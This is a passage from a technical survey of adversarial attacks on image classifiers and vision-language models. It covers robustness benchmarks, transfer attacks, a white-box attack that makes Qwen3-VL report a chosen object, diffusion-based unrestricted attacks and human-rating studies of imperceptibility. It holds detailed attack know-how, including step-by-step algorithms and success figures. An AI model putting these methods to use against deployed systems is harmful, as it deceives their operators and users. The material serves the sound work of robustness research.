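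Targeted runs helped the untargeted attack mainly in the L0 and L2 norms. With a limit of 12,000 queries, the program used 43% of them for targeted runs in L0 and 39% in L2, but under 1% in L-infinity and none in L1. Restarting from random points was a better use of queries in L-infinity and L1.

These are the most robust networks in each category among their 30 defences, as AutoAttack ranks them at its usual budgets:

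| Images | Norm and budget | Accuracy after AutoAttack | Same network after the 12,000-query mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 67.8% (two networks) | 67.8% and 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, 12 | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | L2, 3.0 | 34.3% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | L1, 40 | 40.9% | 40.7% |

The 30 networks in the table are not necessarily the best. For example, the table omits Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network, which kept 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each figure in the table also comes from 1,000 images, so it has a margin of error of about three points. Still, accuracy has improved greatly since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% at the same budget against a weaker attack.

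At these budgets, the new mixture matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 held-out defences in L-infinity, the norm that researchers use most, and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. In L2, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network trained for L-infinity robustness. In L2, AutoAttack left that network with 20.3% accuracy and the mixture left it with 15.5%, so AutoAttack's figure overestimated the network's robustness by at least 4.8 points.

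Over the whole curve, the mixture did better than AutoAttack. Its optimality was at least as high on 10 of the 13 defences in L-infinity, 12 in L2 and all 13 in L1. This comparison somewhat favours the mixture. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below a line, the line overstates the defence's accuracy under AutoAttack. The reference for optimality also comes from the same pool of attacks as the mixture.

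The choice of budget affects rankings. When the team varied it, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two in L-infinity. The choice of norm affects rankings even more. The network that was most robust in L-infinity on CIFAR-10 ranked fourteenth of 20 in L1.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the defences forces on the attacks. These distances define a reference curve, and each defence's score is its own area divided by the area under that curve. This avoids choosing a single budget, but it also counts accuracy at very large budgets, where a perturbation can change what the image shows.

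The curves also let testers use fewer queries. Extra queries can only lower a network's curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop. AutoAttack still has one clear advantage, because it includes Square, which doesn't use gradients. Every attack in the new pool follows gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool will misjudge defences that hide them.

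### Where an L1 budget goes

An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes to an image, so an attack can make a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a second limit on how much any single value may change, and tightened it step by step. They tested three attacks on six ordinary networks and counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

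In all 18 combinations, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success under a second limit of 32/255 or less on the change to any one value. For example, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L1 budget of 20, the L1 version of APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images without the second limit and on 85.0% with a limit of 4/255. A budget of 20 allows 1,275 values to change by 4/255 each, which is fewer than 1% of the values in a 224-by-224 colour image. The limit's effect varied more among networks trained against attacks.

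In two combinations, the tighter limit made the attack more successful. Against an undefended vision transformer on ImageNet, APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% under the L1 budget alone to 67.3% with a second limit added. Every image allowed under both limits is also allowed under the L1 budget alone, so the first search must have missed adversarial examples, making the network look more robust than it was.

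The attacks had to stay within the second limit throughout the search. When Shirian and colleagues instead trimmed a finished perturbation to fit the limit, its success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower, because the attack could not replace the removed changes with others elsewhere.

### More than 100 transfer attacks on the same images

Transfer attacks had no standard test equivalent to AutoAttack, and their designers often chose their own surrogate models, victim models and competing attacks for comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks usually ran for 10 steps and targeted attacks for 300.

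The victims were three other convolutional networks, four transformers (networks that divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another) and five defences. A selection of the untargeted results shows how far these attacks have come since the iterative FGSM of 2016:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
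| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

The success rates in the surrogate column are almost useless for predicting those in the other columns. Iterative FGSM and OPS both fool the surrogate nearly every time, but OPS fools the vision transformer twelve times as often as iterative FGSM does.

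Like momentum, the later attacks are mostly designed to avoid fitting the surrogate too closely. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points. GRA averages the gradients at several nearby points and gives less weight to pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign. MEF searches for an altered image around which the loss stays high, so that a small difference between two networks is less likely to undo the attack. OPS computes gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image.

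DRA retrains the surrogate network so that its input gradients point towards more or less typical images of a class, then attacks it in the ordinary way. Its untargeted success rate of 70.8% is the highest on the adversarially trained network. This fits Demontis and colleagues' earlier finding that a surrogate's usefulness depends heavily on its gradient.

Using several surrogates helps less than these changes do. An untargeted attack that used Liu and colleagues' method on four convolutional surrogates at once fooled the vision transformer 32.2% of the time, while five of the single-surrogate attacks in the table did about as well or better. Its average was 52.2% over the nine networks in the benchmark that were not surrogates, and 66.8% over all 13 when the four surrogates are included.

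### The network that always failed 40% of the time

The results for the adversarially trained network, in the last column of the table, are odd. Iterative FGSM, one of the weakest transfer attacks, scored 39.7% on it, more than on any undefended network except the surrogate. Attacks that were far stronger on the undefended networks scored only a few points higher than iterative FGSM on this one.

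The likely explanation is that the network had already misclassified many of the photographs. Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of altered images whose label differs from the correct one. They describe ordinary images as ones that networks classify correctly, but their formula doesn't exclude images that the victim network got wrong before the attack. By contrast, Suya and colleagues found that the black-box attacks in their survey aim to cause errors on images the network classifies correctly, and are evaluated on such images.

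Wang and colleagues don't give the network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the results suggest an upper limit for its errors. No untargeted attack scored below 38.4%. If images the network first got wrong stayed wrong, it can't have misclassified more than that. Suppose it misclassified 38%. Over the remaining images, the success rates would be:

- iterative FGSM: (39.7 − 38) / 62, or about 3%
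- GRA: (49.7 − 38) / 62, or about 19%
- DRA: (70.8 − 38) / 62, or about 53%

GRA looks only a quarter better than iterative FGSM in the published figures, but on this assumption it is about seven times as good. Another defence, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. It has a similar floor of about 26%, probably for the same reason.

The targeted results support this explanation. All but one of the targeted attacks produced the chosen label on at most 0.3% of images when tested on the adversarially trained network. An ordinary mistake rarely produces one chosen label out of 1,000, so the errors that raise the untargeted success rate barely affect the targeted rate.

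OPS is the exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on that network but only 19.7% on an undefended VGG-16. It also scored between 36.3% and 70.0% on the other four defences. On two of those four, no other targeted attack succeeded more than 3% of the time. These look like untargeted rates put in a targeted table by mistake, though Wang and colleagues don't comment on them.

### Targeted transfer

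In 2016, Liu and colleagues reached a chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time with a single surrogate. The best rates are now far higher, with smaller changes to the image:

| Targeted attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Logit | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
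| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| Learn to Transform | 100% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

An early improvement was simple. Zhao, Liu and Larson proposed in 2021 that a targeted attack should just maximise the target's score, and should take about 300 steps. Attacks such as MI-FGSM had typically taken ten. Calculus shows why the two changes go together. If the surrogate gives the target t a probability p, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

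(1 − p) · (weighted average of the other labels' score gradients − gradient of the target's score)

Once the surrogate is 99% confident in the target, the cross-entropy gradient is multiplied by a factor of 0.01. An attack that adds up raw gradients then hardly changes direction, however many steps remain, even though the victim may need a much larger perturbation than the surrogate did. The gradient of the target's score has no such factor, so later steps can still change the attack's direction. Attacks that rescale each gradient, as MI-FGSM does, avoid most of the shrinkage, but part of each step still lowers the scores of the classes that compete with the target on the surrogate, which may not be the ones that compete with it on the victim.

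Later targeted attacks add variety to the search, as untargeted ones do. Clean Feature Mixup mixes in the internal features of other clean images. Everywhere divides the image into small regions and adds features of the target class to all of them, so that they are present in whichever regions the victim model relies on. Learn to Transform chooses a new combination of image transformations at every step.

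Some of the benchmark's conclusions don't match its own figures. Wang and colleagues write that attacks on a network's internal features consistently transfer better than attacks on its final scores. Clean Feature Mixup does, but Logit, which attacks final scores, transferred to VGG-16 more than four times as often as Po+Trip, which the benchmark classes as an internal-feature attack. They also write that purpose-built targeted attacks generally outperform adapted untargeted ones, and call Everywhere the state of the art in its category. But Learn to Transform, an adapted untargeted attack, beat Everywhere on every undefended victim model.

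Learn to Transform also shows the effect of extra steps. On Visformer, another transformer, its targeted version reached the chosen label on 93.6% of images after 300 steps, while its untargeted version caused any error on only 88.0% after 10 steps. Reaching a chosen wrong label is at least as hard as causing any error, so the untargeted rates in the benchmark are probably some way below what these attacks could achieve with more steps.

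Defences are still much harder to fool with targeted attacks than with untargeted ones. Even Learn to Transform produced the chosen label on only 2.9% of images against the defence DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then removes it with an image-generating model. The same attack scored 42.1% in the untargeted test, which has a looser success criterion.

### Unequal comparisons

A new attack can seem better than it is if its designers compare it only with weak ones. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks failed to beat older ones. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, had an average success rate of 52.7% over the 13 networks, while AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, had 39.9%. Some designers had also tested attacks that transform the image only against attacks that don't, which tend to transfer less well. The two kinds of method can be combined, so it would be more useful to test whether adding one improves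 the other.

Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between attacks with different access. Some new black-box attacks used both a surrogate model and queries to the victim, but were compared with attacks that used only queries. When Suya's team gave one of the query-only attacks a surrogate too, the newer attack was no longer better.

Suya and colleagues also found that attacks with more information don't always perform better. Some services return scores for only their top few labels. The researchers adapted existing methods to this setting and got the best results yet for it, but attacks that use only the winning label still did better, because that setting has attracted more research. An attacker who gets the top few scores could ignore them and use a winning-label attack instead.

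Attacks that run for the same number of steps can also differ in how much computation they use. If an attack averages 20 gradients at every step, ten steps take about as much computation as 200 steps of iterative FGSM. Suya and colleagues argue that a real attacker has limited time, and found that with equal time some attacks could run for more steps and succeed more often. Wang and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, but recommend that researchers report how much computation each attack uses. Many of the top attacks in their tables compute several gradients per step, so part of their lead may come from extra computation. Running iterative FGSM for more steps wouldn't be enough for it to match them, because it overfits the surrogate.

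Saving an altered image can also affect test results, because image files store only whole brightness levels. A pixel that an attack moves by 0.4 of a level returns to its old value when saved. Wang and colleagues advise saving every adversarial example as an ordinary image file before testing it on the victim model.

### When the answer is text

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, not by choosing from a fixed list of labels, so comparing two labels isn't enough to test whether its answer is wrong. For example, if an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make the model identify it as a cat, the model might describe a cat lying beside a dog. That description includes the target but also the original animal.

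Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, point out that many earlier tests would score this as a success, because they measure only how much of the target's description turns up in the answer. (They are a different team from the one whose code Fort examined.) Their own test asks the model separate questions about the same altered image. A complete replacement must pass all three of these checks:

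- asked what the main object is, the model names the target
- asked whether the target is present, it answers yes
- asked whether the original object is present, it answers no

Every answer also had to make sense as language. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the answers. The team asked for a one-sentence description too, but left it out of the success criterion because the model might describe something other than the main object.

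The attack is white-box. A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of tokens, lists of numbers that each represent one small region, and passes them to a language model. Zhang and colleagues choose a second image that shows the target and make each token of the altered image resemble the token at the same position in that second image. They maximise

average of cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_target) ) over all positions i

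where fᵢ is the token at position i. In Qwen3-VL, their main victim, each position has four such tokens, which enter the language model at different layers, and the attack aligns all of them. Borrowing a device from the Carlini–Wagner attack, it writes the change as δ = ε·tanh(w) and optimises w, so no value can ever move by more than ε.

They tested 469 pairs of photographs. The model began to report the target at much smaller budgets than it needed to forget the original:

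| Budget | Qwen3-VL confirms the target | Complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms the target | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 4/255, the same altered images give a success rate of 81% or 38%, depending on the question. Even a complete replacement may keep part of the original scene. In one example, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps from the original photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion, in which the language model turns conflicting visual evidence into a coherent story.

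They compared their method with two others. One changes the image so that the model answers one question with a prepared sentence about the target. It did well on that question, but often failed when the team asked for a description or asked whether the original object was there. Its complete replacement rate stayed at about 24% as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. The other method, which the team adapted from an untargeted attack, never achieved a complete replacement. Over the same range of budgets, the share of cases in which the model denied the original object rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model almost never named the target. Removing the original object and inserting the target are therefore separate tasks.

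Making a model repeat a fixed sentence is easier still. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bailey's team, who used a perturbation budget of 4/255 to make the model LLaVA output a chosen string 94% of the time but couldn't make it assert a false fact consistently with the same budget.

Attacks on videos worked with even smaller changes. At 1/255, where each value moves by at most one brightness level, the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of cases and replaced the original completely in 35.9%. However, the attack altered only the frames that the model would sample, so a model with a different sampling rate could receive unaltered frames.

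These figures measure how little change is enough when the attacker has the victim's weights. Zhang and colleagues didn't require the images to fool other models or to survive compression and resizing. An attacker without the weights must rely on transfer, and according to their review, most such attacks on vision-language models allow 8/255 to 16/255. They typically use CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared space, and move the whole image's position in that space towards the target's. A more recent method by Jia and colleagues also matches groups of similar patches, which may lie in different parts of the two images. For these attacks, researchers usually count how much of the target's description appears in the answer, so the success rates can't be compared with the rates of complete replacement above.

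## 2020 to 2026: newer semantic attacks and tests with human observers

In 2018, Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the hue of every pixel in an image by the same amount. This can turn a red truck green without looking odd, but it also turns faces green. Designers of later semantic attacks tried to avoid changes that look wrong. Some set rules for which colours each part of an image may take, while others used a network trained on natural images to generate the altered image. Many claimed that people wouldn't notice the changes, and a large study with human observers tested that claim in 2025.

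### Recolouring by region

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) chooses colours separately for each region of a photograph. A segmentation network first finds the regions, such as walls, trees and people. People keep their original colours, plants stay between green and yellow, and sky and water stay between green and blue. Everything else may take any colour.

ColorFool uses the Lab colour space, in which L is lightness, a runs from green (−128) to red (127), and b runs from blue (−128) to yellow (127). It leaves L unchanged and adds one random shift to all the a values in a region and another to all the b values. If a lawn's a values run from −40 to −10, the attack draws a shift between −88 and 10, which keeps every pixel on the green side of neutral. The rule works less well for a sunset. If the sky's b values run from 20 to 60, the shift must lie between −148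 and −60, which pushes an orange sky towards blue although orange is natural at sunset.

On trial n of N, the attack applies only n/N of the shift it has drawn, and it stops as soon as the model's answer changes. It needs the model's answers but not its weights. With ResNet-50 as the attacked network and 3,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rates were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (attacked) | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | Quality score |
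|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% | 4.88 |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 4.93 |
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without colour ranges | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% | 5.24 |

Both kinds of colour attack transfer far better than the two norm-bounded attacks. The cruder colour shift transfers best, probably because it recolours the whole image, including the parts a classifier relies on most. On CIFAR-10, a defence that included adversarial training on repeated-FGSM images cut the success rate of repeated FGSM from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool's stayed above 99%.

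The quality score comes from a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph. Unaltered photographs averaged 5.23 and ColorFool's images averaged 5.24, which Shamsabadi and colleagues took as a sign that ColorFool's images look good. But the version without colour ranges also scored 5.24, and they describe its colours as unrealistic, so the score evidently does not detect unrealistic colours.

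*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes another colour attack of the time, Adversarial Colour Enhancement. The attack passes every pixel through a colour curve made of several straight pieces and adjusts the pieces by search rather than drawing colours at random.

### Changing a latent code

A diffusion model is trained to remove noise. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. One such model, Stable Diffusion, runs these steps on a compressed version of the image called a latent code, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels.

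Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, used Stable Diffusion to alter existing photographs. Their attack, ACA, works as follows:

1. Use a captioning network to describe the photograph in words. The caption guides the denoising.
2. Encode the photograph and run the denoising steps backwards, which turns its latent code into a block of noise, z_T.
3. Adjust an extra input to each denoising step until denoising z_T gives back the original photograph.
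4. Add a change δ, which starts at zero, to z_T. Denoise and decode the result.
5. Give the new picture to a surrogate classifier and compute the loss on the correct label, minus 0.1 times the mean squared difference from the original.
6. Update δ to raise this total, using the momentum rule of MI-FGSM. Clip every entry of δ to between −κ and κ, and return to step 4.

Step 6 is a norm-bounded attack. Chen and colleagues limit the noise with the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ, the same kind of limit as 8/255 on pixels. "Unrestricted" here means only that no fixed limit applies to the pixels. Their formula also requires the finished picture to be "natural", but no step of the algorithm checks this. They rely on Stable Diffusion to draw natural pictures.

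They also had to simplify the gradient, because computing it exactly means going back through every denoising step, which needs too much memory. They replaced that part of the calculation with a constant of about 14.58, which cancels when the attack divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. ACA therefore computes the gradient at the finished latent code and applies it directly to the noise, ignoring how denoising spreads a change in one entry of the noise across the picture.

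Chen and colleagues report that ACA transfers to ordinary networks better than earlier unrestricted attacks, by an average of 13.3% to 50.4%. They ran each earlier attack with its default settings, so the attacks may have changed the images by very different amounts. ACA's changes are large. *SCA* (2024), which presents a competing attack, reports an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 decibels between ACA's images and the originals. That is a root mean square change of about 72/255, three times the size of the single-surrogate perturbations that Liu and colleagues used in 2016.

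*AdvDiff* (2023) adds adversarial guidance while a diffusion model generates an image. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also does this, moving the partly finished image after each denoising step in the direction that makes the victim model more likely to give a chosen target label. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) keeps the regions that matter most for recognising the object and changes the rest. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) treats staying close to the original and fooling the classifier as conflicting goals, and handles them in two separate stages.

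*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) drops the denoising steps. It encodes the image with Stable Diffusion's encoder, changes the latent code to fool a surrogate model, and decodes the result. The gradient passes through only the decoder, so the attack doesn't need ACA's shortcut. To help the adversarial image transfer to other models, the attack optimizes the code over many random transformations of the image and smooths the code from time to time.

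Li, Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, used an older kind of generator that has separate input codes for an image's class and for its other visible properties. Their attack changes the second set of codes in small steps until the target model's prediction changes. The correct label survives only if the generator draws the class it was given, a weakness shared by Song and colleagues' 2018 method. Li and colleagues found that their images looked better than PGD's, but they let PGD change MNIST digits by an L2 distance of 15.86. On 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that is a root mean square change of 0.57, which is enough noise to ruin any digit.

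### Substitutes for a pixel budget

ColorFool limits the attack by restricting its parameters to a range, which is easy to enforce. But most objects can still take any colour, so the attack can make a lemon look like a lime, as the 2018 colour shift could.

ACA's limit on latent distance has a different weakness, since equal changes to a code can have very unequal effects on the picture. Suppose a decoder draws the four-pixel image from two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which both start at zero:

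- first and second pixels = 0.5 + 0.2·z₁
- third and fourth pixels = 0.5 + 5·z₂

With a latent budget of 0.1, an attacker can set both numbers to −0.1. The first two pixels darken slightly to 0.48, while the other two turn black. A's lead over B falls from 0.6 to 0.08 and its lead over C from 0.8 to −0.24, so the label becomes C. A latent budget of 0.1 has allowed a pixel change of 0.5. Real decoders are far more complicated, and *SCA* warns that even small latent changes can alter the final image significantly.

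Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to limit how different two images look. They used LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations of an image classifier:

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is a long list of the network's activations on image x. LPIPS rescales the activations at each position in a layer to have length 1, then adjusts for the layer's size. If one position has activations (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance is 0.28. If the altered image gives (6, 8) instead, the distance is zero, because (6, 8) has the same proportions as (3, 4).

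Their strongest attack maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L is a margin loss like Carlini and Wagner's. The second term is zero while the image stays within the perceptual budget ε and grows once it leaves. On 100 ImageNet classes, this attack reduced the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4% accuracy.

Training against perceptual attacks protected classifiers more broadly than training against L2 or L-infinity attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers on the worst of five other attacks: L2, L-infinity, warping, recolouring and changes based on JPEG compression. Accuracy was 32.5% after perceptual training, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L-infinity training.

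A perceptual budget still depends on a neural network's measure of difference matching human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS agreed well with human judgements across seven kinds of attack at several strengths. They also note that the distance at which a change becomes visible may vary from image to image, so a single ε can be too strict for some photographs and too lenient for others.

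People can judge the images only after an attack has made them, because researchers can't collect opinions at every step of the search. Their answers also cover only the question the researchers asked.

### The SCOOTER definition and test

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that many designers of unrestricted attacks had either not checked how their images looked or had relied on automatic scores. They first wrote down a formal definition. Suppose an image x has one correct label and the model f gets it right. An altered version x′, whose change no pixel norm defines, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

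1. The label people most often give to x′ is the label they most often give to x.
2. The model gives x′ a different label.
3. |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how real or modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a tolerance.

The definition explicitly includes attacks with a norm bound in latent space, such as ACA. It excludes the winning attack from a 2021 contest for "unrestricted" attacks on ImageNet, because it limits the pixel change, with a different limit for each image. The definition also excludes images generated from scratch, which have no original.

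The third condition compares altered images with real ones from the same source, so an altered image may be blurred or badly lit, as ImageNet pictures often are. In practice, the test compares averages over many images, so an attack could pass even if some of its images look obviously wrong. For example, if people rate three altered images 2 and a fourth −2, the average is 1, the same as for real images that all score 1.

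Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, each with a separate group of online participants. All six attacked a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of 4/255. The original images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence. The team removed or cropped pictures with watermarks, borders or filters because people might have mistaken these features for signs of an attack.

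Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). To take part, people had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Six further items checked their attention. Three were badly corrupted images, and three contained written instructions to choose a certain answer. The team discarded the ratings of anyone who failed two. In the first study, these checks and dropouts reduced the number of participants from 128 to 74. Across all six studies, 346 participants remained.

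The team set the tolerance Δ at 0.2. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three studies and recorded how much the average rating of real photographs varied. In the most variable study, the average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around a mean of 0.92, so a tolerance of 0.2 just covers the variation. The tolerance therefore reflects how much the choice of raters can affect the result, not the point at which people begin to notice a change.

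Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that real and altered images look alike. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference, and finding none doesn't prove that the two sets look alike. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 between the scores of real and altered images, in either direction.

### Six attacks that people noticed

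All six attacks failed. The gap in this table is the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones:

| Attack | Success on the network | Altered images | Real images | Gap | GPT-4o's rating of altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (2018) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | −0.91 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | −1.41 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | −1.50 |
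| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | −1.51 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | −0.63 |

The colour shift is Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, and cAdv is Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack. Natural Color Fool recolours regions using colours from a collection of real scenes. The last three attacks use diffusion models. The smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance.

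Newer attacks weren't reliably harder to notice. The 2018 colour shift had a smaller gap between the ratings of real and altered images than cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack. With AdvPP and ACA, people also doubted the real photographs, which scored only 0.59 and 0.72, and spent longer on each image. This is a reason to compare gaps as well as the ratings of altered images. The colour shift beats ACA on rating alone, but ACA does slightly better on the gap.

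The comparison favours attacks that rarely succeed, because participants saw only successful images. AdvPP fooled the network on 241 photographs, and those may have needed the least change. Natural Color Fool succeeded on more than 2,700, including many on which the other attacks failed. In a seventh study, the team tested a transfer attack that looks for the smallest change that fools a group of surrogates. Its gap of 1.01 was the smallest of all, but it still failed the equivalence test, and it fooled the victim on only 3.6% of photographs.

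Attacking a hardened network probably made the changes easier to see. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the sample images in some of the attacks' original papers look less heavily altered than their own. They defend using a hardened network as a realistic test, and found almost no correlation between how real an image looked and how many of four ordinary networks it also fooled. But those images were made to fool the hardened network, and the same attacks might need much smaller changes to fool an ordinary one.

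The participants also knew to look for modified pictures, practised on examples, and saw 50 images from the same attack, enough to learn its typical flaws. They probably noticed more than someone scrolling past one altered photograph would.

### Cheaper substitutes for human raters

One SCOOTER study costs about £215. To test whether a model could replace the human raters, Fazlija and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, which rated each image separately for at most $4.90 per attack. It rated 95.8% of real photographs positively. For four of the attacks, it rated 88.7% to 94.7% of altered images negatively, but it did so for only 61.4% of ACA images and 29.5% of AdvPP images.

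GPT-4o therefore failed on the two attacks that people also found hardest. A bad rating from GPT-4o is a useful early warning that people will notice an attack, but its good ratings are weak evidence that they won't, since it rated AdvPP's images 0.50 on average and people rated them −0.52. Newer models may do better.

Automatic image metrics did worse. A combined score from eight of them ranked ACA last and Natural Color Fool first, even though people found Natural Color Fool's images the most obviously modified. Part of this may be due to sample size. Several of the metrics compare whole collections of images, and one of these, the Fréchet distance, tends to be larger when there are fewer images. The two attacks with the fewest images, AdvPP and the colour shift, had the two largest distances.

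Metrics that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they also predicted human ratings poorly. The best of the 15 tested, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.46 for the colour shift and at most 0.27 for any other attack. LPIPS was among the 15, which seems to conflict with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that it agrees well with people, but the two studies made different comparisons. Laidlaw's team compared different kinds and strengths of attack, while SCOOTER compared images from a single attack, which differ less and are harder to rank.

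### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

SCOOTER's third condition makes "unrestricted" narrower than it was in Brown and colleagues' 2018 contest, which accepted any image that people clearly recognised as a bird or a bicycle. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish a perceptual threat model, which contains only changes that people can't see, from an unrestricted one, which also contains visible changes that don't change the true label, such as a bright sticker on an object.

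Many real attackers need only the second. For example, the cropped boxing stream that Gilmer and colleagues describe would fail SCOOTER's third condition and still evade the copyright filter. The third condition makes more sense where a person inspects each image and would reject one that looked edited. It is also a fair test of any attack that its designers call imperceptible, and SCOOTER's evidence on that claim is strong.

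The ranking could be nearly reversed for a system that nobody watches. People rated Natural Color Fool worst, but it fooled a hardened network on 92.2% of photographs, compared with 8.1% for AdvPP, which looked best. Natural Color Fool would be the greater threat to such a system, as long as people can still tell what its images show.

SCOOTER asked participants to rate how modified each image looked but not to name the object, so it assumed the first condition of the definition rather than testing it. That assumption is least safe for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn in an abstract way. More than half of the ACA images they checked also fooled all four of the other networks. That transfer would be impressive if people could still recognise the objects, but if they couldn't,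 some of those networks may not have been wrong.

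## How the families overlap and where surveys disagree

Because the five families are named for different parts of an attack, each name leaves the other parts open. Where it does, the table gives the usual choice:

| Family | Allowed change | Success criterion | What researchers score | Access needed | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | open, usually an Lp distance | any wrong label | an input | weights, queries or a surrogate | success rate at one budget, or average distance |
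| Targeted | open, usually an Lp distance | one wrong label chosen beforehand | an input | weights, queries or a surrogate | success rate for a stated choice of target, or average distance |
| Transferable | open, often L-infinity up to 16/255 | any wrong label or a chosen one, given by the victim | an input on a second model | the surrogate's weights, and sometimes queries to the victim | success rate on the victim |
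| Neuron-coverage | open, either a rule (such as equal brightening) or a norm | an error or a disagreement, plus newly active neurons | a test suite | neuron outputs, and weights if the search uses gradients | coverage and number of errors |
| Semantic | a property such as colour, pose or hair | any wrong label or a chosen one, while the correct label survives | an input, sometimes with human raters | weights, or only the model's answers for random searches | success rate, sometimes with human ratings |

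### Attacks that belong to several families

Untargeted and targeted are alternative success criteria, but either can go with a norm bound or a semantic change, and with scoring on the same model or a second one. Attacks exist for all eight combinations:

| Goal and scoring model | Norm-bounded | Semantic |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, same model | PGD | rotation and translation |
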